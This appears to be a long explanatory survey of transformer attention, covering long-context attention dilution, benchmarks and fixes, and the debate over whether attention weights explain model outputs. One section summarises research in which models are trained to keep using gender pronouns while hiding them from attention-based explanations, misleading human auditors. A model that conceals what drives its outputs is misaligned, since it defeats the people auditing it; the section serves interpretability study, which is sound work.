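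Barbero and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a small change to a token can affect the final vector. The limit is a constant times a sum over these paths, where each path contributes the product of its attention weights. The proof treats the attention weights as independent of the input and replaces normalisation with constants. They suggest that models use early tokens well partly because those tokens have more paths, and use late tokens well because of a learned preference for recent text. This is plausible, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, and many paths with tiny weights may have very little effect.

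The same squeezing can make different texts almost indistinguishable. A head that attends evenly to 999 ones followed by a zero computes a mean of 0.999, compared with 1 for a sequence of only ones. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, the closest value below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds to 1 and the two sequences give the same result. Barbero and colleagues prove a related result for whole transformers. If two texts are identical except that one repeats the last token at the end, and the effect of position fades with distance, their final vectors become arbitrarily similar as the texts grow.

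In their tests, Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024, began to get the last digit of sequences like this wrong when they were about 300 digits long. It did much better when the zero came first. A hint that the digit was "not necessarily a 1" also helped considerably, so the model must still have been able to recover the zero from the input. In Gemma 7B, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the final vectors further apart. Ordinary text and code are much less repetitive than these sequences, so the effect should be weaker there.

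### How current models do on long text and code

Most older tests of long inputs measure recall, the ability to find an answer somewhere in the input. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 models on tasks that they can't solve by matching words. In six of the tasks, the model has to track something that keeps changing, such as the balls under a row of cups or the orders in a market. Two of these six use real code repositories. In one, the model sees some files and a long series of commits (recorded changes), and has to write three to five lines of the final version. The lines may appear in the input, but the model has to work out which version is current. In the other, it has to find two consecutive commits that are in the wrong order.

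With inputs of 512,000 tokens, commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly perfectly on recall. When they had to track cups, piles of coins or market orders, they often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing. The strongest open-weight models scored above 90% on recall at 128,000 tokens but also scored near or below the baselines on the tracking tasks. Some models' scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

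These failures may have causes other than attention. To track coins through a long series of moves, a model has to apply every move in order, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code and gave thinking models about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, which isn't enough to write out every step of a very long input. Thinking models often ran out of these tokens and did worse than their base versions.

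Other tests also suggest that input length is only part of the difficulty. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions that required chaining logical rules. Most did well on short chains, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond 10 steps, and several approached the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 steps. All the inputs were well within the models' official length limits, but longer chains came with longer inputs, so the test can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of longer input.

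*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) provides a better comparison, because its synthetic tasks get harder while the input stays at 128,000 tokens. Several models, including commercial ones, did well on the easier versions, but performance dropped steeply for all models as the difficulty rose. Since the input length didn't change, length alone can't explain the drop.

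### Finding information and using it

A model can fail because its heads don't attend to the relevant passage, or because they attend to it but the model draws the wrong conclusion. *CL-bench Life* (2026) similarly sorts errors on messy everyday documents into "context ignored" and "context misused". These labels describe the model's answers, so a model may appear to ignore a passage that its heads did attend to. To distinguish the two failures, researchers need to measure attention and also change it to see how the answer changes.

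In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of connections. If the list contains A→F and F→C, a model that starts at A has to find F and then C. Each point on the correct path has only one outgoing connection, so the task requires repeated lookup but almost no other reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on individual steps fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens.

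The query-focused retrieval heads described earlier still ranked the right connection among the top 5% at most steps, but the share of attention it received fell sharply. Ye and colleagues conclude that the heads still find the relevant information but that their signal becomes diluted. However, a top-5% ranking narrows the search without necessarily singling out the right connection. If each connection takes up 20 tokens, a 32,000-token list contains 1,600 of them, and the top 5% includes 80.

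Sharper attention doesn't always explain better retrieval either. Tokui and colleagues found that differences in sharpness did not fully explain why wider heads did better.

### Scaling scores with length

If the margin has to grow like ln n, a model can multiply its scores by ln n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposes multiplying them by s ln n, where s is a trained number for each head. In the earlier example, this changes the weight of the relevant position to

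n^(sm) / (n^(sm) + n − 1)

The result depends on whether the margin is above or below 1/s, which is 5 when s = 0.2. A margin of 10 then gives a weight of more than 0.99 at both 1,000 and a million tokens, while the weight for a margin of 4 falls from 0.20 to 0.06. A head can thus stay sharp when it has a clear match and spread its attention when it doesn't. The theorem of Veličković and colleagues doesn't apply to this method because it amounts to lowering the temperature as the text grows.

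Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. Scaling lowered the training loss by about 0.008, and the scaled models predicted text better than the standard one at up to about ten times the training length. To test the models on longer texts, Nakanishi changed the rotary position encodings without further training, which hurt the standard model even on short texts. Part of the scaled models' advantage on longer texts may therefore come from coping better with that change.

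Results on retrieval are mixed. In tests that hide a passkey in a long text, *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that the method helped with almost every position encoding. In *Softpick* (2025), the method raised accuracy from 73.0% to 87.0% at one length but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.0% at the next longer length.

It is also unclear whether ln n is the right factor. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove that ln n is right in a simplified model. In that model, all tokens collapse towards the same direction with less scaling, and each token attends only to itself with more. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how many competitors have scores close to the highest one. It is ln n if all competitors trail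 the highest score by the same fixed margin, as in the derivation above, but real text may not follow this pattern.

Hayase and Karakida tested other powers of ln n. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted texts beyond its training length best with a power between 2 and 2.5. When they let a small GPT model learn its own factor for each length, a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted best. In a similar experiment, Nakanishi had found that the learned factors closely followed a logarithm, but Nakanishi's fit allowed a constant offset and Hayase and Karakida's didn't. An offset can make a logarithm look like a lower power, so the two results may be compatible.

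### Boosting selected tokens during generation

Scaling all scores by the same factor also strengthens misleading matches. Ye and colleagues' method, DySCO, strengthens only selected tokens and requires no training. Before the model generates each token, DySCO runs roughly the lower half of the network and averages the attention of a few retrieval heads. It picks the tokens that together received at least 95% of this attention, up to 8,192 tokens, and adds a constant to their scores in every head. A constant of ln 4 multiplies a selected token's e^score by 4, which would raise a weight of 0.18 to 0.47 if no other token were selected.

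The table shows accuracy on the path-following task. Uniform scaling multiplies all attention scores by a factor that Ye and colleagues tuned for each range of lengths.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 67% | 32% | 21% |
| with uniform scaling | 82% | 68% | 40% | 19% |
| with DySCO | 79% | 71% | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 45% | 19% | 1% |
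| with uniform scaling | 59% | 46% | 25% | 2% |
| with DySCO | 65% | 51% | 33% | 2% |

Since DySCO changes only attention, its gains are good evidence that spreading attention too thin causes some of the errors. But most of the loss at 32,000 tokens remains, and the smaller model hardly benefits at that length. Either DySCO often boosts the wrong tokens there, or these models have other problems that more attention doesn't fix.

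On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points at 128,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, it raised the score from 43.4 to 51.2. Choosing the tokens with random heads instead of retrieval heads still gave 47.0, so almost half of that gain didn't depend on retrieval heads. Selecting the tokens once and keeping them gave 47.5, which suggests that the relevant tokens change as the model writes. DySCO adds about 60% to the computation for each generated token, but only 4–6% to the total when a model reads 128,000 tokens and writes 8,000.

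### Sparse attention

A model can also leave out most tokens instead of boosting a few. In sparse attention that selects positions, a first step that takes little compute scores the earlier tokens and keeps the best k, and softmax then divides the weight among only those. If k = 2,048 and the relevant token is kept, with an attention score 10 above each of the others, it gets a weight of 0.91 no matter how long the text is. If the first step misses the relevant token, the head can't recover it.

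This should reduce thinning, but evidence that it makes models more accurate is limited. Ye and colleagues describe existing sparse methods as mainly trading accuracy for speed or memory. *Softpick* studies a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. The replacement found passkeys about as well as softmax, but no better. One suspected reason is that its normalisation also shrinks the weights of the few relevant tokens in long texts. Thinning can still occur in the full-attention layers of hybrid models.

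### Training on code with distant dependencies

A model may also use long inputs poorly because it had little practice during training. In many long documents, the last few paragraphs are usually enough to predict the next word. In *OctoLong*, Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026) therefore built training texts from code that depends on distant definitions. They start with a Python file, find the functions and classes it uses, including those from other repositories, and place the code that defines them before the file. They then repeat this for the newly added code, for up to ten rounds or until the text reaches 128,000 tokens.

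To measure the dependencies, they calculated what share of the last 8,000 tokens became at least 7.4 times more likely when a model could see the whole text instead of only a short stretch before them. The share was 7.1% in these texts, compared with 1.8% for code from single repositories and 0.9% for books.

Paul and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of about 50 billion tokens, 12% of which came from this source. They report substantial gains in long-range retrieval, tracking changes and understanding repositories. The result supports training on such data, but their main comparison was with an older mixture that also differed in other ways. It contained 30% books instead of 10%, and 4% academic papers and similar documents instead of 19%, so some of the gain may come from these differences.

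## Does a large attention weight show that a token mattered?

Most of the experiments so far checked an attention pattern by interfering with the model. Without this check, many people shade each word of a text by its attention weight and present the darkest words as the reason for the output. In 2019, several papers began to dispute whether such pictures explain anything. In the small classifiers they tested, a word's attention weight was a rough and often misleading guide to its importance.

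### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what caused the output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a model reads a short biography and predicts that the person is a physician, not a surgeon. Highlighting "practices medicine" would be plausible, but unfaithful if the model actually relied on "Ms." In that case, highlighting "Ms." would be faithful, even if readers found it unconvincing.

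An explanation's faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the model's prediction is correct. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, count a wrong prediction as explained if the explanation identifies what produced it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures.

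People can judge plausibility by looking at the highlighted words, but to test faithfulness, researchers have to compare the weights with something else, such as the effect of deleting a word.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) made this comparison for models that classify texts, answer questions, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

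They used two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient estimates how much the output would change if the word changed slightly while the attention weights stayed the same. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

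The table gives average values of τ for some of their tasks, with a range where the classes differ. In the column for separate words, the encoder processes each word on its own, so a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours.

| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
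| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

With the LSTM, attention agrees only weakly with either measure. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because any word can influence any of the LSTM's vectors.

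Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of those words could lower τ, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. But the same noise should also affect the models that process words separately, whose correlations are much higher. It should also weaken the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, yet on nearly every task these two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out. Jain and Wallace also grant that neither measure gives a word's true importance, and that attention might still agree with both measures about the top few words.

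### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. The output often barely changed, even in many texts where one word had received a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had put a large weight on "waste" and given a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. With the large weight on "was" instead, the probability was still 0.01.

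Such weights are easy to find because the output puts few constraints on them. A two-class classifier in effect turns the vector of each word t into a single number sₜ, and its output depends only on the weighted average of these numbers, Σ αₜ sₜ, where αₜ is the attention weight. In a film review of average length, 179 words, the weights must sum to 1 and give the same weighted average as before. These two constraints leave at least 177 independent ways to change the weights.

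The LSTM adds to this freedom because it can spread the evidence through the whole review. If every word has an s between −4.8 and −4.4, any set of weights gives a probability between 0.8% and 1.2%. If "waste" instead had an s of −6 and every other word had 0, moving all the weight off "waste" would raise the probability to 50%. The hospital records may contain cases like this second one. Changing the weights did change the output when the model predicted diabetes, and Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those records are nearly decisive.

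*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated both parts of the study on medical texts. Correlations were again modest for the LSTM, and most predictions stayed the same when the attention weights were changed.

These results show that other weights would have led to the same prediction, but the heavily weighted words may still have contributed a lot. For example, if every word has nearly the same s, a word with a weight of 0.9 supplies about 90% of the average, even though any other word could have replaced it.

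### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith set the attention weights of chosen words or sentences to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. If h is the original average, and the removed item has the vector hₜ and the weight αₜ, the average changes by

αₜ (h − hₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

So the effect depends on both the item's weight and how far it is from the average. In the following example, each sentence has a single number instead of a vector, and the original average is 2.8.

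| Sentence | Weight | Number | Average after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1 | 4.4 |

Removing the sentence with the largest weight has the smallest effect, because the others already average close to 3.

The experiments tested classifiers with five or ten classes, trained on questions sorted by topic and on reviews of films, products and businesses. Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But the two effects were often nearly equal, even when the items' weights differed by 0.4. In most texts, removing the item with the largest weight did not change the predicted class.

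Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the predicted class changed, ranking them by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, or by the product of the two. A ranking that identifies what the decision depends on should need few removals. Ranking by attention often needed fewer than a random order. However, in ten of the 16 models whose encoders let words influence each other, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

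The gradient has some advantage here, because it estimates the effect of changing the same weights that the test sets to zero. The result still counts against the attention ranking, since the test is meant to show whether a better ranking exists.

Many models changed their prediction only after losing a large share of the items, partly because the texts are redundant. A question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough. The number of removals needed also depended on the encoder. Models with recurrent encoders needed the most, and models that combined only neighbouring words needed fewer. Models without an encoder needed far fewer, and in these models attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better.

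### What counts as a fair alternative?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model learns to compute attention weights as it learns the rest of its parameters, but Jain and Wallace had searched for the altered weights separately for each text, so no model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

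They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. F1 scores on the six tasks fell by between 0.004 and 0.069. They dropped the two news tasks because the losses there were so small, reasoning that studying a model that doesn't need attention would teach little about it. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For records without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between these models, so it is less surprising that a deliberate search can find very different weights for those records.

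They then trained a second model to copy the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Because they trained it on all the texts at once, they could not choose new weights separately for each text. They measured the difference between the two models' weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 0.69. In all four remaining tasks, they found models whose weights differed from the original's by at least 0.4 on average and whose F1 was about the same.

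Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the earlier search made attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is, but their full results still allow a lot of manipulation. On film reviews, one trained alternative reached a difference of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model. On anemia records, a difference of 0.576 did not lower F1. F1 dropped noticeably at such large differences only on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.690.

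Their main evidence in favour of attention comes from another test. They trained a simple model that processes each word separately and forced it to average the words with weights from outside the model. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
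| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best or nearly best on every task. The weights of the model trained to differ did worse than equal weights on both sets of reviews. So the original LSTM had learned to put weight on words that are informative on their own.

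But this doesn't settle whether its weights are faithful. The test shows whether a different model can use them, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that it measures a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model. The LSTM trained to attend differently predicted as well as the original while attending to words that were useless to the simple model. Its vectors at those words must have contained information from elsewhere in the text, and the original LSTM could have spread information in the same way.

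### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep using certain words while giving them almost no attention. If a is the total attention weight on these words, they added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ ln(1 − a)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the words get no attention weight, 0.69λ when they get half of it, and 4.6λ when they get 99%.

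In one task, the model identified whether a biography used male or female pronouns. In another, it distinguished surgeons from other physicians, using data that Pruthi and colleagues had altered to make gender more predictive. For a third task, they added an unrelated sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review itself. The table shows accuracy and the attention weight on the penalised words, with λ = 0.1 for the penalised models. For BERT, the weight is the largest given by any head.

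| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, LSTM | 63.3% | 100%, weight 96.8% | 100%, weight below 0.001% |
| Pronouns, BERT | 72.8% | 100%, weight 99.7% | 99.9%, weight below 0.001% |
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4%, weight 50.3% | 96.4%, weight 0.08% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2%, weight 99.7% | 97.1%, weight below 0.001% |
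| Film reviews, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9%, weight 77.7% | 60.6%, weight 0.04% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8%, weight 96.2% | 90.7%, weight below 0.01% |

The pronoun task is the clearest case, because the pronouns determine the right answer and accuracy is much lower without them. The method also worked in translation, where attention on the matching source words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. On film reviews, however, reducing attention to the relevant words made the LSTM much less accurate.

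Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models got around the penalty. The LSTM moved information about the pronouns into neighbouring vectors before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training, the LSTM still answered over 99% of cases correctly. A model without an encoder can't move information between vectors in this way. It instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which compensated for their small weights, and its accuracy dropped to about 50% when those weights were set to zero.

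The highlights also misled people in a small study, in which three graduate students saw predictions about occupation with words highlighted by attention. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of predictions when they saw the original attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the original ones.

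This is a serious problem for someone auditing a company's model, because the company could have trained the model this way. It is weaker evidence about models that nobody trained to deceive. However, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) report in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* that training without that aim can also produce accurate models whose attention doesn't identify the relevant part of the input. They studied tasks in which only a small part of the input determines the answer, so they knew where a model should look. Training methods that favour sparse attention made the weights more informative.

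### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that models can reach the same prediction with very different attention weights, and that in recurrent models the weights agree poorly with gradient and deletion measures of importance. They disagree mainly about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights are a problem for that purpose. They argue that alternatives are no objection to an explanation that only has to be plausible, and that people have to judge whether such an explanation is convincing.

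Serrano and Smith's removal experiments found that a large attention weight is an unreliable sign that an item mattered. These experiments test the question most directly, because they change one item's contribution at a time and compare attention with other rankings. Their result is compatible with Wiegreffe and Pinter's, which showed that the weights are not arbitrary.

There is little reason to start with attention if the aim is only to find the words that influenced a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why researchers use attention for this when saliency methods estimate each input word's influence directly. It also notes that the debate mostly concerns simple recurrent classifiers with one attention layer. A transformer has many layers and heads, which makes its attention weights harder to interpret for three reasons.

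### A weight doesn't give the size of what it multiplies

An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. The position with the smaller weight contributes more than five times as much. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the whole product. For position i attending to position j, this is

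contribution = Aᵢⱼ × |xⱼ W_V W_O|

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and the bars give the length of the vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it.

They applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The special token that BERT puts between passages often receives very large weights and serves as an attention sink. Its transformed vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. More common words also tended to have shorter transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), although word frequency had almost no relation to the weights.

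For other tokens, the correction is usually smaller. The standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged 22% of the mean, so a token with a weight of 0.4 will usually still contribute more than one with a weight of 0.1. But in the head with the widest variation, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

In a German-to-English translation model, the correction improved the match between attention and the word pairs that people had marked as translations of each other. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 with weights alone and 25.0 with the full contribution, compared with 28.4 for an existing alignment program. These figures match each source word with the English word the decoder had just received. The choice of English word mattered more than the correction. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead used the word the decoder was about to write, the error rate with weights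 alone rose to 47.7, so shifting the same attention pattern by one word can lead to quite different conclusions.

A contribution's length doesn't show its direction either. Two contributions of equal length can cancel out if they point in opposite directions, and the copy-suppression head described earlier lowers the probability of the word it attends to.

Some differences between attention weights have no effect on a head's output. A head of width 64 that attends to 1,000 tokens turns 1,000 weights into 64 numbers, so there are at least 935 independent ways to adjust the weights slightly without changing either their sum or the output. In 2020, Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. A short text may have no such part.

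### After a few layers, positions hold more than their own tokens

In the first layer of a transformer, a weight on position 2 is a weight on the token at position 2. In later layers, the vector at that position also contains whatever earlier heads have added to it. In 2019, Brunner and colleagues reported a high degree of mixing across transformer layers. The recurrent models above similarly mix words before their only attention layer.

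Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace attention weights back to the input tokens. The method averages the heads of each layer into one table of weights, then gives half of each position's weight to the position itself to account for the residual connection. Finally, it multiplies the tables of successive layers.

Take three tokens and two layers. In layer 1, position 2 gives a weight of 0.8 to position 1 and 0.2 to itself, and position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 gives 0.9 to position 2, 0.1 to itself and nothing to position 1. Adding the residual connection changes the row for position 2 in layer 1 to (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the row for position 3 in layer 2 to (0, 0.45, 0.55). The rollout for position 3 is then

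0.45 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.55 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.18, 0.27, 0.55)

Token 1 gets a share of 0.18, although position 3 never attended to it. Its information could have travelled through position 2.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each token to the final position. If there is only one route, its narrowest pipe sets the limit. Here, token 1 gets 0.40 (the smaller of 0.45 and 0.40), token 2 gets 0.45 and token 3 gets 0.55. These values don't have to sum to 1, because the calculation treats each token separately.

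| Token | Attention in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both methods correct for mixing, but they use only attention weights, so they ignore the length and direction of the vectors and everything that feed-forward layers do. The equal split between the residual stream and attention is a convention, and what a real layer adds to the stream can be much larger or smaller than what it receives. If many heads attend to a sink that contributes almost nothing, both methods can still assign it a large share.

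### Other routes to the output

A token can matter without receiving much attention. At the last position, the current token is already in the residual stream, so it can affect the output without being attended to. A token can also help produce the query, which determines where a head attends. Attention weights show where the values came from, but not what produced the query. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the induction head attends to "Sally" because of the second "Aunt". If the prompt ended with a different word, the head would attend elsewhere.

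Conversely, a heavily attended token can be unnecessary if other heads carry the same information. In the Qwen3.5-9B experiment described earlier, one layer lost most of its attention to the correct word pair, but later layers still retrieved the answer. Redundancy also complicates deletion tests, because a model may use two tokens that supply the same fact but need only one of them.

### Attention weights in large language models

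In Llama-3.1-8B, every pair of tokens has 1,024 attention weights, one for each head, so judging a token's importance from the weights first requires choosing which heads to use. In the DySCO experiments described earlier, boosting the tokens that retrieval heads attended to improved Qwen3-8B's score about twice as much as boosting those that random heads attended to. The weights of well-chosen heads can therefore help identify useful tokens, but an experiment was needed to find those heads.

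*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses more than raw weights. Its method works backwards through the model from the predicted token. At each attention head, it multiplies the weight on a position by how far the value there pushes in the relevant direction, which accounts for the vector's size and direction. Tracing the result back to the input accounts for mixing. The method also follows the queries and keys that produced each weight. Its token scores, like those of established attribution methods, passed a check in which the researchers altered input tokens and measured the effect on the prediction.

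Even with these corrections, a large contribution didn't always mean a causal role. Chen and colleagues used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Alice". The method attributed large contributions to the heads that earlier interventions had identified as responsible for this task, but also to components in the first layer. On matched prompts without the task, the responsible heads in layers 2 to 6 were among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency for first-layer components barely changed. Those components seem to contribute roughly the same thing whatever the task, so we can't tell from a single prompt whether a large contribution is related to the task.

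The same kind of check can be applied to attention in ordinary applications. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and assigns attention weights to the sentences of the case. The paper treats the weights as a partial explanation and tests them by removing the sentences with the largest weights and checking how the predictions change. The result supports the weights only if removing other sentences of similar length changes the predictions less.

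## Does an attention pattern reveal what a head is doing?

Attention weights are a poor guide to which words mattered, but they might still show what a head does. If a head attends from every token to the one before it, "previous-token head" is a reasonable name for it.

Luger and colleagues studied the rhyming head with HeadVis, a tool that displays a head's attention patterns on many ordinary texts. In their other cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the patterns reveal most of what one head does but very little about another.

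### A head with three behaviours

Earlier work had found a head in an early layer that helps the model track the length of the current line of text. It attends from one line break to a previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the head also attends between the pieces of years and long words. The tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the remaining three digits, and the head attends from "776" to "1" in "1776". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

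Tokens that look different to a reader can have similar queries and keys, so the three behaviours might really be one. To check, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each separated into clusters that matched the three behaviours. Directions with a lot of variation don't necessarily affect the attention scores, so they treat this analysis as a source of hypotheses. A more direct test would split the head into three heads and check whether together they reproduce the original.

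The description of how the head responds to years was still incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor their analysis of the underlying features had revealed this limit. Patterns on ordinary text are good for finding cases where a head attends, but finding where it stops requires inputs chosen to test its limits.

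### The city that does not belong

Another head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one text, it attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for. So the head doesn't simply link teams to their players.

Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences in which five cities "are all cities in" a certain country, although one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

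The head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, explain this. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. They compared queries with keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head applied W_Q and W_K, the similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17, so the head changes the similarity from positive to negative.

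The foreign city gets the most weight because the other cities score so low. If the four domestic cities score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, softmax gives the foreign city 65% of the weight among the five, although nothing raised its score.

On ordinary text, this rule is much harder to recognise. In one example, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The text is about a trip to Zambia and mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit, before this "a". An earlier head attends from "a" to that name and writes Zambia-related features at "a", and the later head matches those features with the ones for Ivory Coast. A reader who sees only the tokens and weights cannot discover this.

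When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, to 0.10. This fits the rule that the head suppresses matches within the same country. But the median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original 0.87. Switching off the earlier head would test its role more directly than examining its pattern and OV circuit does. Luger and colleagues regard same-set suppression as only part of what the head does with places.

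### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To find out why a head attends to a position, Kamath and colleagues use QK attribution, the method of splitting scores into feature pairs that they applied to the Aunt Sally prompt. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each residual stream vector from a small number of features. The vectors at the query position i and the key position j then become

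xᵢ = Σₐ zₐ fₐ + b + e

xⱼ = Σ_c y_c f_c + b + e′

Here fₐ and f_c are the features' directions, zₐ and y_c are how active the features are, b is a constant called the bias, and e and e′ are whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

score = Σₐ Σ_c zₐ y_c (fₐ W_Q W_Kᵀ f_cᵀ / √d) + terms that contain b, e or e′

Each term in the double sum is the product of a query feature's activity, a key feature's activity and a number for that pair. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that this number depends only on the model's weights, so it stays the same for every text. The last step is to rank the terms by size and look up what their features represent.

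Suppose a head has to choose between three answers, A, B and C, each of which is a year. With invented numbers, and ignoring all other positions, its scores might split as follows:

| Query feature and key feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "about to answer" and "year" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "about to answer" and "correct answer" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| bias and "correct answer" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total score | 4 | 8 | 4 |
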